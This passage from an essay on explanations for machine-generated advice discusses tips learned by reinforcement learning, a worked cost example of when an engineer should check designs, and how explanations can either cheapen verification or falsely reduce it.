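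Odd advice can also work if people can try it out. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Wichinton Park Sinchaisri used machine learning to find short tips that would bring people's decisions closer to the best strategy. They tested the tips on people managing a virtual kitchen by assigning jobs to workers with different skills. These tips improved performance more than tips chosen by simpler methods. Participants also combined them with their own experience and discovered further improvements. A tip is much less than a full explanation, but in a game people can soon see whether it saves time.

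### Making a check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues' idea that people weigh the effort of checking helps explain these results. In an invented example, an engineer reviews unexpected designs, 20% of which are wrong. Using a wrong design costs $1,000. A full check costs $300 and always finds the mistake. Checking a design prevents an average loss of 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, which is less than the check costs, so it makes sense for the engineer to use the designs unchecked.

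Now suppose each design comes with an explanation that identifies the one assumption the design depends on, and the engineer can test that assumption for $50. If this test also finds every mistake, checking saves an average of $150 per design. The explanation improves the engineer's decisions without making any design seem more likely to be right.

But the same explanation could do harm. If it convinces the engineer that only 3% of the designs are wrong, a check seems to prevent a loss of just $30, which is less than its $50 cost. The engineer skips it, although 20% of the designs are still wrong.

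An explanation is not useful just because it saves time. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who read explanations were the fastest of the three groups, but many seem to have saved time by checking less. Passages also saved time, but left people to compare the answer with the text themselves. Similarly, telling a driver about an accident on the freeway gives them something to check, while saying "This is the most efficient route" does not.

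Some solutions have no quick check that an explanation could point people to. In the longest chess endings, a player who asks why a move wins would have to follow hundreds of further moves to confirm the answer. An explanation in words might make the player more willing to accept the move, but an equally plausible explanation would do the same for a bad move.
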